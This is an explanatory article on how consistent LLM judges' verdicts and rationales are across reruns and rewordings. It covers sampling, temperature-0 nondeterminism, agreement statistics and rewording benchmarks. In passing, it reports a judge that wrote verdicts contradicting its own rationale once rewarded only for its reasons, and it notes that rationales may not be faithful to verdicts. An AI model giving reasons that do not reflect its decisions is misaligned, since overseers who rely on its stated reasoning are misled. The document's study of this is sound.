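# Consistency of reasoning judges' verdicts and rationales when they are rerun or reworded

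## How a reasoning judge reaches a verdict and writes a rationale

A reasoning judge is a language model that grades other language models' answers, writing out its reasons before giving the grade. Developers use these judges for tasks such as ranking two short stories, where simple checks like test suites and answer keys can't determine how good an answer is. The grade is called the verdict and may be a preferred answer, a pass or fail, or a score. The written reasons are called the rationale. When developers use the verdict as a reward for training another model, they call the judge a generative reward model.

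Developers were already prompting off-the-shelf chat models to grade answers when Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained models to write a check of a solution and then answer "Yes" or "No". Two months later, Mahan, Van Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, did much the same for comparisons between two answers. By 2026, large developers had built the method into their main training runs. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify and now has the model in training act as its own judge.

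### One comparison, from instruction to reward

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a short example of a judge comparing two answers. A user asked for powerful ads for a product called Tips, built on the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100 characters. Answer A offered four slogans with hashtags and never named the product. Answer B offered three labelled options that each named the product, but left out the "in advance" idea. The judge, OpenAI's o3 model, was told to list its reasons in order of importance before giving a verdict. Its reasons were that A broke the length limit while B kept to it, that A never mentioned Tips, and that A did use the "in advance" wording but B met the other constraints better. It chose B, as a human expert had.

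Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used comparisons like this one to train a model for creative writing. The model in training, known as the policy, writes two stories for one prompt. The judge receives the prompt and both stories and is told to decide "which reply better fulfills the instruction" and print a tag for A or B. A training step then makes the winning story more probable and the losing one less probable, relative to a frozen reference model. The policy then writes a new pair, and the process repeats.

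The rationale plays no part in that training step. The same is true in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its large open model, where the judge reasons through a pair of answers but only its overall scores serve as reward. An earlier NVIDIA report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), explains how the reward is calculated. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the judge compares each with the next in a circle, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover every pair. In each comparison, the judge gives both answers a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). If the scores tie, the ranking's distance from 3.5 is added to the better answer's score and subtracted from the other's, so two answers scored 4 with a ranking of 2 become 5.5 and 2.5. An answer's base reward is the average of its scores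 from its two comparisons, before some adjustments for length. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) uses a coarser rule, in which an answer earns 1 if the judge finds it at least as good as a reference answer and 0 otherwise.

The older kind of reward model outputs only a number. *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes such a model as passing the request and the answer through a language model and converting the internal values of the last layer directly into a score. Zhang and colleagues show what this can miss with a school maths problem in which two streaming services cost $10 *each*. The solution under test had overlooked the word "each", but the number-only model scored it 0.999 out of 1 for correctness. The generative verifier wrote out a step-by-step check, flagged the faulty line and ended in "No", and its averaged score was 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues picked this example, so it is weak evidence of how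 often this happens, but it is clear enough how writing helps, since the verdict can be based on the written steps. Writing also introduces chance, because the judge has to select its words, whereas a number-only model computes its score without any random draw.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities. For a token with logit $z_t$ at temperature $\gamma$ the probability is

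$$p_t = \frac{\exp(z_t/\gamma)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i/\gamma)}$$

The software draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Temperature sets how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. Suppose a judge is about to print A or B, the logit for B is one unit higher, and no other token has any chance. The probability of B is 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 100%, so Zhang and colleagues describe the output at 0 as deterministic. This is true of the formula, but deployed systems do not always behave this way, and some verdicts still flip at that setting.

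Developers choose the temperature to suit the task. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced *ConsistRM*, a method that trains a judge on its agreement with itself. They drew eight judgments per item at temperature 1.0 during training, because they needed the judgments to vary, and then tested the trained judge at temperature 0.

Small chances of picking a different token add up over a long rationale. Suppose a rationale is 300 tokens long and the most likely token has a 99% chance of being picked at every step. The chance that a run picks the most likely token every time is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Most departures will be harmless, such as swapping one synonym for another. But each token depends on the text before it, so a rationale that happens to open with an ad's length limit will probably continue differently from one that opens with the ad's tone.

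### Rationale first, then verdict

The order of writing matters here. The judge draws a rationale, and then draws a verdict given that rationale. Write $x$ for everything in the prompt, $r$ for the rationale and $v$ for the verdict. The probability of a particular rationale together with a particular verdict is

$$P(r, v \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\, P(v \mid x, r)$$

and the probability of the verdict alone is the sum of this over every rationale the judge might have written:

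$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(v \mid x, r)$$

Raychev and colleagues define their "thinking" judge in this two-step form. A single run is therefore one draw from a joint distribution over rationales and verdicts. They also train "answer-only" judges, which give a verdict without reasons. Many papers call both kinds generative reward models.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 70% of the rationales a judge might write about the Tips ads focus on the length limit and the product name, and that these end in B 95% of the time. The other 30% focus on the missing "in advance" idea and end in B only 40% of the time. The overall chance of B is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40, which is 0.785. About one run in five therefore returns A, even though the ads and the instruction are unchanged. Of the runs that return B, about 15% have a rationale about the "in advance" idea, so a reader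 who sees only one run could get an unusual rationale for a common verdict.

It is impossible to sum over every possible rationale, so developers estimate the sum by sampling. Zhang and colleagues sample 32 rationales by default, record the probability of "Yes" after each one, and take the average. In one of their printed examples, a problem about the equation of a line, the rationale identifies the error and ends in an unqualified "No", yet the average probability of "Yes" is 0.438. The runs may have split between confident yeses and confident noes, or each may have ended close to a toss-up. Readers can't tell which from the one printed rationale, nor can they tell from it that the result was close.

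Training on verdicts does little to narrow the range of rationales. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, point out that a reward for correct verdicts depends only on $P(v \mid x)$. Two judges with the same chance of a correct verdict earn the same reward, even if they tend to write very different reasons. Wang and colleagues also gave the Tips ads to a smaller OpenAI model, o3-mini. It too chose B, but its stated reasons were that B had a heading promising fewer than 100 characters, used emoji and labelled its options. This shows that a verdict reveals little about the reasons that came before it, though comparing two different models doesn't measure how much one judge varies from run to run.

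A judge can write a rationale and then give a verdict that contradicts it. One judge began to do this when Wang and colleagues rewarded it only for its reasons. The order in which a judge writes its rationale and verdict doesn't show whether the rationale is faithful, meaning whether the stated reasons produced the verdict.

### Kinds of judging and kinds of rationale

The Tips comparison is an example of pairwise judging, in which the judge compares two answers and picks one. A pointwise judge reads a single answer and scores it, or passes or fails it, as the verifiers of Zhang and colleagues do. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses language models as reward models in both ways, and also in a listwise form, where the judge reads a whole set of answers at once. The NVIDIA judges are a hybrid, since they read answers in pairs but score each one separately.

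Inconsistency looks different in pointwise and pairwise judging. A pointwise judge may give an answer 4 on one run and 3 on the next, which may or may not change which answer ranks first. When a pairwise judge changes its verdict, the winner changes. Pairwise verdicts also can't always be put in order, as scores from a single pass can, because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

"Rationale" can also refer to two different texts. Many current models first write a reasoning trace, which the developer may hide, and then a reply for the user. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the format: special markers enclose the reasoning, and a summary follows. A judge built on such a model may therefore leave a long trace, a short displayed explanation and a verdict, with chance entering at each stage. Sometimes only one of the two texts exists. The instruction that Raychev and colleagues use asks for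 nothing but the verdict tag, so any reasons their thinking judge gives are in the trace. The reasons that Wang and colleagues collected from o3 are displayed text, written because the instruction asked for a list. A company that stores "the rationale" may be storing either one. The traces are also the easier of the two to lose: in ordinary conversation, DeepSeek's models discard the reasoning from earlier turns when a new message arrives. (That rule concerns what the model rereads, and a company could still log the text elsewhere.)

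### Changes that should leave the verdict alone

Some changes do not alter the question the judge has to answer, so ideally they would not alter the verdict either. The simplest is resampling, which means running the same judge again on an identical prompt with identical settings. Rewording changes the phrasing of the instruction but keeps its meaning and the answers under judgment, as when "which reply better fulfills the instruction" becomes "which reply does a better job of fulfilling the instruction". Deciding whether two phrasings ask exactly the same thing takes judgment, however. In pairwise judging, the order of the answers can also be swapped, which should change only the label on the winner.

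Developers guard against order effects more than against variation between reruns. Raychev and colleagues had the judge compare every pair in both orders and discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* also describes judging each answer in both positions. But Raychev and colleagues ran the judge only once per order, because they had found that a majority vote over 5 or 16 runs improved accuracy only modestly and decided that this did not justify the extra computation. That choice is reasonable, but when the two orders yield opposite winners, the verdicts don't show whether the judge favours the first position or would have changed its verdict on a plain rerun.

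A judge can change its verdict between runs without being faulty. The instruction in that study allows only A or B, not a tie. If two stories are equally good, a judge that picks each one half the time over many runs is reporting their quality about as accurately as the format allows. The result becomes misleading when someone keeps only one run and treats its verdict as settled.

People keep judges' rationales for practical reasons. A developer investigating a strange reward wants to see what the judge was responding to, and someone whose work a judge has marked down may want to know why. Sun and colleagues warn that a rationale at odds with its verdict can mislead users, most seriously in high-stakes settings. But even a rationale that fits its verdict perfectly is only one of many the judge could have written. How much of the verdict and the reasoning would have stayed the same on another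 run or under another wording? If much would have changed, can the one rationale on file still serve as an audit record, an account that lets someone who was not there establish why the decision was made and check it?

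## How often the verdict changes when the same prompt is run again

Running the same prompt again is the simplest test of a judge's consistency, because only chance can change the verdict. Some judges give the same verdict almost every time, while others are close to random on particular items. Part of this variation arises because researchers use at least three different measures of how often verdicts change.

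### Counting changed verdicts

Suppose a judge compares two answers 20 times, choosing A in 14 runs and B in 6. The flip rate is the share of runs that do not give the most common verdict, which here is 6 out of 20, or 30%. If $n_v$ of the $N$ runs give verdict $v$, then

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max_v n_v}{N}$$

The disagreement rate is the chance that two fresh runs give different verdicts. Suppose the judge picks A 70% of the time in the long run. Two runs can differ by going A then B or B then A, so the disagreement rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. When the judge gives verdict $v$ with probability $p_v$, the general formula is

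$$\text{disagreement rate} = 1 - \sum_v p_v^2$$

The disagreement rate is the right measure for predicting whether a rerun would match a single stored verdict. It is never smaller than the flip rate, and it is nearly twice as large when flips are rare.

Flip rates also depend on the number of runs, because the "most common verdict" is whichever one happened to come out ahead. A judge that tosses a fair coin between A and B has a true flip rate of 50%, but its measured flip rate would average about 44% over 50 runs, 38% over 10 and only 25% over 3. It is therefore misleading to compare a flip rate from 3 runs with one from 50. Counting the share of pairs of runs that differ avoids this problem. (In the example, 84 of the 190 possible pairs differ, or 44%.)

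Raw agreement can also flatter a judge when one verdict dominates. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the case of two raters who each use one of two labels 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by luck alone, so an agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that luck would produce:

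$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the example it is about −0.05. Researchers measure self-consistency by treating two runs of one judge as the two raters.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of runs. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that "A" against "tie" counts less than "A" against "B". Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

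Alpha and kappa can be low even when verdicts rarely change. A judge that gives nearly every summary a 4 out of 5 could repeat its score on 90% of them and still have an alpha near zero, because chance alone would produce about as much agreement. Both statistics measure how well reruns preserve the distinctions a judge draws between items, so they don't give the chance that a particular verdict will change.

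### Close comparisons flip most

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran each comparison 50 times with two small OpenAI models as judges, GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025), both at temperature 1. The 29 questions covered ten categories, from coding to ethics, and each came with two good answers that Yagubyan had chosen to be close. The instruction asked for exactly one label, "A", "B" or "tie", so the judges gave verdicts without writing reasons first.

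The mean flip rate was 13.3% for one judge and 13.9% for the other, or 13.6% overall. For each judge, 8 of the 29 questions (28%) had flip rates above 20%. The question-by-question results show no flips on 11 questions for GPT-4o-mini and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini, although the paper's summary gives 8 and 10. The highest flip rate was 56%, on a reasoning question. It could exceed 50% because there were three possible verdicts, and the most common one, "tie", came up in only 44% of runs.

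Yagubyan mistakenly takes the 13.6% to mean that about one in seven evaluations would change on a rerun. The chance of a change is the disagreement rate. The flip rates for each question give an average disagreement rate of at least 18% for each judge, which is closer to one in five.

The flips seem to come mostly from comparisons between answers of similar quality. Yagubyan also had the judges score each answer separately from 1 to 10, again 50 times. The average gap between the two answers to a question was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and questions with almost no gap often had high flip rates. A single score typically differed from that answer's average by about 0.6 points, so one round of scoring could not have reliably ranked most of these pairs either.

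Verdicts flipped more often on coding, writing and reasoning questions than on knowledge or roleplay questions, but most categories had only two to four questions, so this difference is only suggestive. Yagubyan also reports a mean flip rate of 2.9% for 14 "easy" questions and 23.6% for 15 "hard" ones. This adds no evidence about closeness, because Yagubyan used the flip rates to decide which questions were easy. A developer comparing a strong answer with a weak one should still expect fewer flips than this study found.

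A bigger problem with using the study to measure resampling is that Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the 50 prompts for a question were not identical. If the recorded labels refer to the answers, a judge that always picked whichever came first would have a flip rate near 50% without any sampling noise. If the labels refer to positions, a judge that always preferred the same answer would have a similar flip rate. The paper uses "A" in both senses. The 13.6% therefore mixes order effects with sampling noise, and readers cannot separate the two using the published counts.

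A smaller test compared two versions of the instruction, using two judges and ten questions, with 20 runs per version. The most common verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. But the second version also told the judge to "think step by step", which is more than a change of wording. Neither version was run in a second batch of 20, so it is unclear how often the most common verdict would have changed with the same instruction.

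Yagubyan then used the 50 runs to estimate how many runs a developer needs for a stable majority verdict. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. The majority of three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and the majority of eleven matched it 95% of the time. For the 15 questions that flipped most, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 were not enough to reach 95%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

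### Steadiness depends on the task

Haldar and Hockenmaier kept the prompts fixed, so their results are a cleaner test of resampling. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B three times each at temperature 0.6. These open-weight models date from mid-2024 to spring 2025. On SummaC, a collection of news summaries, the judges had to say whether a summary was factually consistent with its article. On MT-Bench, they compared two chatbots' conversations with a user and could choose either one or declare a tie. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs.

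| Judge | Checking summaries (SummaC) | Comparing conversations (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

All three judges were less consistent at comparing conversations, and none reached 0.8 on either task. Qwen3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench items. When three runs are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so its disagreement rate on this task was at least about 26%. That is higher than the 18% floor for Yagubyan's judges, even though the temperature was lower and the answers stayed in the same order between runs.

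These are also closer to reasoning judges. The MT-Bench instruction required a short explanation before the verdict, while the SummaC instruction required only a 0 or a 1. The DeepSeek and Qwen models also write a reasoning trace without being told to. Verdicts were least steady on MT-Bench, so written reasons don't guarantee a steady verdict. This doesn't show that explaining caused the flips, because the two tasks also differ in difficulty and in the number of possible verdicts.

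In a third task, the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. DeepSeek's and Qwen's ratings agreed well across runs on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had very low alphas on fluency. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that a judge's reliability depends heavily on the quality it is rating. That may be right, but modern summaries tend to be fluent, and even a few disagreements lower alpha sharply when most items deserve the same score.

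### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

Lowering the temperature makes a judge's scores vary less between runs. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times each at three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of a response's five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores ranked the responses about equally well at every temperature, but the responses were easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels.

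In Yagubyan's study, ten further runs per question at temperature 0 brought the mean flip rate down to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's verdict still flipped on seven questions and split evenly on one of them. Yagubyan suspects that small numerical differences on OpenAI's servers caused the remaining flips. But if the order of the answers still varied between runs, as it did in the main experiment, a strong order effect would also produce an even split. Using ten runs instead of 50 also slightly lowers the measured flip rate.

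Other studies show more clearly that outputs can change at temperature 0. Identical logits would give identical text at this setting, but rounding can make the logits differ slightly between runs. Computers round the result of each addition to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the total. In 16-bit half precision, for example, 2048 + 1 rounds to 2048. Adding 1 to 2048 twice therefore gives 2048, but adding 1 + 1 first and then 2048 gives 2050.

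A model computes every logit from long sums, and the rounded result depends on the order in which the terms are added. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change that order. If two tokens are almost tied, the rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and every later token then follows from different text. A judge that writes a long rationale before its verdict encounters more of these near-ties than one that prints a single letter.

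*Exact on Paper* (2026) measured how much output changes between runs when models answer questions rather than judge. Restarting the server and sending the same requests again changed 24.56% of the generated texts, 3.01% of the final answers and 1.38% of the grades. Sending the requests in a different order raised these figures to 29.00%, 3.57% and 1.72%. No texts changed in "batch-invariant" mode, which makes each result independent of the other requests in the batch, so the randomness is avoidable, at least for someone who runs the server.

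*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) also traces differences between reruns to the make-up of batches. At temperature 0, 12% to 58% of responses were identical across reruns, depending on the model and the condition, while 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts on whether the model had refused a request flipped. In both studies the text changed far more often than the outcome. If judges behave the same way, they may repeat a verdict at temperature 0 but give a different rationale for it.

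Judges change some verdicts when rerun, even at temperature 0. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reran a judge that sorted scientific questions by their outcome. The two reruns agreed with the original labels on 96.7% and 93.3% of items, with kappas of 0.95 and 0.91.

*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, the open-source safety-evaluation code of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The code called its grading model without specifying a temperature, so the provider silently applied its default of 1.0. On items near the boundary between pass and fail, up to about half of 20 identical runs disagreed. A pass or fail in a safety evaluation may decide whether a developer releases a system.

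Tamba then set the temperature to 0 and, in some conditions, also restricted the model to its single most likely token. The verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs. Across 690 calls to models from two providers, this is good evidence that a temperature of 0 does not guarantee a fixed verdict. It is weak evidence of how often verdicts change across a whole evaluation, because borderline items are the most likely to flip. The abstract does not name the grading models or mention whether they wrote reasons.

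An output that repeats exactly is still a single sample from everything the judge might have written, a problem Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) call "fixed randomness" in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*. They had three judges evaluate the same answers 100 times, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. These were older judges, and the instruction asked for the verdict before the explanation. Agreement between the three judges ranged from 0.167 to 1 depending on the seed. Anyone who fixed the seed would have seen only one of these values and could have reproduced it exactly.

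Temperature 0 has a similar limitation, since it can make a judge repeat a verdict that it would reach in only a minority of runs at temperature 1. Suppose a judge has three possible ways to open its rationale. The first has a 40% chance and leads to B, while the other two have a 30% chance each and lead to A. At temperature 0 the judge always takes the first opening, because it is the most likely, and returns B. At temperature 1 it returns A in 60% of runs.

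Haldar and Hockenmaier found that switching off sampling lowered accuracy on SummaC only slightly. Qwen3 scored 79.2% without sampling and averaged 79.4% for a single sampled run, and the drops for the other two models were also about the size of the usual variation between runs. The gap was clearer against a majority vote over three runs, which reached 80.6%.

### A steady judge can still be wrong

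*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how widely a judge's consistency across reruns can differ from the quality of its scores. In this audit, completed in August 2026, twelve judges scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, usually three times each at temperature 0.7. The judges ranged from Llama 3.3 70B, from late 2024, to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026. They returned only scores, in replies of at most 100 tokens, without writing reasons first.

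The judges' scores changed little between runs. On the Portuguese essays, which were scored from 0 to 1,000, differences between runs accounted for only 7.8% of the variation in scores, or a standard deviation of about 43 points when one judge scores the same essay repeatedly. Sunkavalli also calculated a reliability coefficient that compares real differences between essays with the noise between runs. Nine judges reached 0.8 with a single run, and the other three reached it with two.

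The differences *between* judges were much larger. On average, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, scored 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below them, a gap of 219 points between two judges that had each been fairly consistent. The usual check, correlation with human scores, did not reveal this gap, because a correlation stays the same if a judge takes 100 points off every essay. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56.

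With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on those from the judge Nova Lite. Averaging repeated runs would have made Nova Lite's scores more stable but just as harsh. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 also made little difference, shifting no judge's average by more than 9 points.

The exact numbers warrant caution because the Portuguese human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, with no information about who the markers were. The English essays offer a better comparison because two trained people scored each one. Their averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Sunkavalli describes the judges as wrong in judge-specific directions, but they differed mostly in how far off they were. Eleven of the twelve were too harsh on the Portuguese essays, and all eleven that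 scored the English essays were too harsh on those.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, also found that a consistent judge can be biased. In their pairwise comparisons, the small model Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself more than any other judge tested, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it also had the strongest bias towards one answer position.

A judge that is rerun at a later date may also no longer be the same model. In Sunkavalli's audit, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average Portuguese score by 133 points, and one older model became unavailable partway through the study. Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point to a different version. A verdict that changes after six months may therefore reflect a new model rather than chance, and it would be hard to tell which without a record of the exact version.

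### Newer models and reasoning judges

Recent models seem steadier than the ones Haldar and Hockenmaier tested, but the best evidence comes from judges that were not allowed to reason. Norman and colleagues measured self-agreement for 16 judges in March and April 2026, with three to five runs per item at temperature 0. The average was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set that includes maths and coding. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scored about 0.98 on both. But Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning trace in Gemini and the other models that have one, to keep the judges comparable. They say their results may not hold with it on. The 100-token limit in Sunkavalli's audit also left little room for reasoning.

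One classroom test includes reasoning models. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) graded the homework of 23 students five times with each of four OpenAI models. With GPT-4.1, 65.2% of the students (15 of 23) got the same total in every run, and no student's total varied by more than 1 point. With GPT-5, a reasoning model from August 2025, only 13.0% (3 of 23) got the same total in every run, and one student's total varied by 5 points. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, the largest variation was 6.5 points.

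GPT-4.1 ran at temperature 0, while the GPT-5 models required a temperature of at least 1. Because the model and the temperature changed together, the comparison can't show whether reasoning caused the variation. Requiring an identical total is also a strict test, since one changed mark on one question fails it. Still, a student whose teacher used GPT-5 in this way would have faced that variation whatever its cause.

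*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that 33 of 205 models offered no control over temperature. They include OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family, and Anthropic's releases from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards. Some of these models reject the setting, but others accept it and silently ignore it, so a developer could request temperature 0 and wrongly believe it had taken effect.

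Fixing the random seed is the usual fallback, but it does not reliably make the output of hosted models reproducible either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as its main judge and found that the service accepted a seed but its output still wasn't reproducible. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), a hosted model failed to reproduce its output in all four comparisons with identical requests and seeds, while all 34 repeated calls matched exactly on a server the researchers controlled. Four comparisons is a very small sample, and the hosted service may have discarded the seed. Customers usually can't tell whether that has happened, so they can only find out how steady a verdict is by paying for more runs.

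## How often the verdict changes when the instruction is reworded

When a judge gives a different verdict after an instruction is reworded, the new wording may be responsible, but the verdict might also have changed if the original instruction had simply been rerun. Counting the disagreements between two wordings therefore overstates how much the wording matters. To correct for this, researchers run each wording more than once and measure how often the verdict stays the same. Yagubyan's small test of two instructions lacked this repeat baseline.

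### Subtracting the judge's own noise

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) subtracts a judge's agreement with itself on repeated runs of the same wording from its agreement across two wordings. Suppose a judge says YES to a statement 90% of the time under one wording and 70% of the time under another. Two runs of the first wording agree if both say YES (0.9 × 0.9) or both say NO (0.1 × 0.1), which gives a probability of 0.82. For the second wording, the probability is 0.58. The repeat baseline is the average of the two, 0.70.

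Suppose a judge chooses between two verdicts, and picks the first 90% of the time under one wording of the instruction and 70% of the time under another. One run of each wording will agree with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.66, so the two wordings disagree 34% of the time. Two runs of the same wording would already disagree 30% of the time on average, so rewording adds 4 percentage points of disagreement.

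In general, let $p_k$ be the chance of verdict $k$ under the first wording and $q_k$ its chance under the second. Then

$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\right) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

In the example, the chance of YES falls by 0.2 and the chance of NO rises by 0.2, so the right-hand side is −½ × (0.04 + 0.04), which is again −0.04.

Squares can't be negative, so the expected difference is zero only if the two wordings produce the same probabilities. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that two different prompts almost never do. A statistical test that finds a difference from zero is therefore not very informative, and the size of the difference matters more.

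The size of the score also doesn't show whether the majority verdict changed. In the example, YES is the majority verdict under both wordings, so a developer who took a majority vote over many runs would see no change. A judge that went from 60% YES to 40% YES would also score −0.04, but its majority verdict would change.

The agreement score can also make a large shift look small. If a developer ran the judge once on each of 1,000 statements like the one in the example, about 900 would pass under the first wording and 700 under the second. A drop of 20 percentage points in a published pass rate is serious, even though the agreement score fell by only 0.04.

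### What rewording cost 25 judges

Bellibatlu and colleagues took 880 items from human-labelled datasets and wrote five instructions for each of four tasks. They gave every item to each judge with two of the task's five instructions, and ran each prompt twice. The table shows how much agreement the judges lost on average, after subtracting the repeat baseline.

| Task | Items | Possible verdicts | Average loss of agreement |
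|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the coherence of a summary | 250 | 1 to 5 | 0.181 |
| Checking whether a statement is factually correct | 250 | YES or NO | 0.057 |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 130 | A or B | 0.045 |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 250 | A or B | 0.034 |

All but one of the 25 judges ran at temperature 0. Most of those judges nearly always repeated their verdicts when rerun, so their loss is close to the share of items on which the new wording changed the verdict. For example, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same coherence score on 99.2% of reruns but on only 77.2% of items when the wording changed, a loss of 0.220.

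Bellibatlu and colleagues treated any loss below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice. They also grouped the judges by developer, because models from one developer tend to share training data and methods. Seven of the judges came from Alibaba, and together they provide less evidence than seven unrelated models would. With this grouping, the losses on coherence and factuality were still clearly above 0.02. The loss on preference narrowly missed that standard, and the loss on relevance fell well short of it. All four losses would have met it if the researchers had counted every judge as independent.

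The result for factuality depends on the threshold. The researchers chose 0.02 after seeing the first judge's results, and at 0.05 only coherence would have passed.

Much of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale, which allows more ways for a verdict to change than a choice between two labels. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss fell by 59%, from 0.181 to 0.074. It was still the largest of the four, but only about 1.3 times the loss on factuality instead of three times. A different dividing line would have removed a different share. Most of the changed scores had moved by only one point, which matters less when averaging scores over thousands of summaries than when choosing between two of them.

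The judges varied widely. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062 and Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.332. Model size doesn't clearly explain the difference, since three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters did not improve consistently with size.

These figures may not apply to reasoning judges. The instructions asked for a bare label, such as "Answer YES or NO only", and Bellibatlu and colleagues switched off reasoning traces wherever the provider allowed it. A judge that reasons first might understand both wordings as the same question, or the new wording might change its rationale. They tested neither possibility. They also included no OpenAI models and few of the largest models from other developers.

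### Noisy judges can look insensitive to wording

Subtracting the repeat baseline can make an inconsistent judge look less sensitive to wording than it is, because a judge that often disagrees with itself has less agreement left to lose. Suppose a judge always says YES to a statement under one wording and always says NO under another. Its score is −1, the worst possible. If a coin toss then replaces its verdict on half of all runs, it says YES 75% of the time under the first wording and 25% under the second. Its score improves to −0.25, even though the wording matters as much as before on the runs without a coin toss.

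In an early trial for the study, a wrongly configured setting lowered the repeat baseline to 0.864 and hid the whole effect of rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left out of their averages any result with a repeat baseline below 0.90, which excluded 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task. This rule could have biased the averages, since the baseline is part of the score. Including the excluded results lowers the average coherence loss from 0.181 to 0.158 and changes the other averages by 0.005 or less, so the main findings don't depend on the rule.

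The same problem affected a comparison between running Claude Haiku 4.5 through direct requests to Anthropic's service and running it through an agent harness (software that wraps a model so that it can carry out longer tasks). The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and offered no control over temperature. The loss from rewording was 40% to 86% smaller through the harness, depending on the task.

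Haiku's coherence scores became less consistent in the harness. Its agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560, and the share of scores that differed between wordings rose from 21% to 44%. The measured loss from rewording still shrank, from 0.206 to 0.124, because Haiku's agreement with itself on repeated runs fell even further, from 0.998 to 0.684. This was one judge in one harness, but it is a good reason to report the repeat baseline alongside the measured loss. Developers who run a judge inside a harness should also test it there.

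### When two instructions ask the same thing

A change of verdict counts against a judge only if both instructions ask the same question. The first version of Bellibatlu and colleagues' benchmark, which they withdrew after review, did not meet this condition. One of its factuality instructions asked "does this response contain factual errors?", so NO meant that the response was accurate, while YES meant accurate under the other instructions. The benchmark therefore recorded a judge that answered both correctly as inconsistent. The apparent flip rate was almost the same for every judge, which suggested that the benchmark was at fault.

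The first version had other serious faults. It described 75 hand-written items as coming from existing benchmarks, and it always put the correct answer first in comparisons, so a judge that always chose A would have looked perfect. It also concluded from three judges, all from one developer, that the task matters more than the choice of judge. With 25 judges, the two matter about equally, and Bellibatlu and colleagues have retracted the claim.

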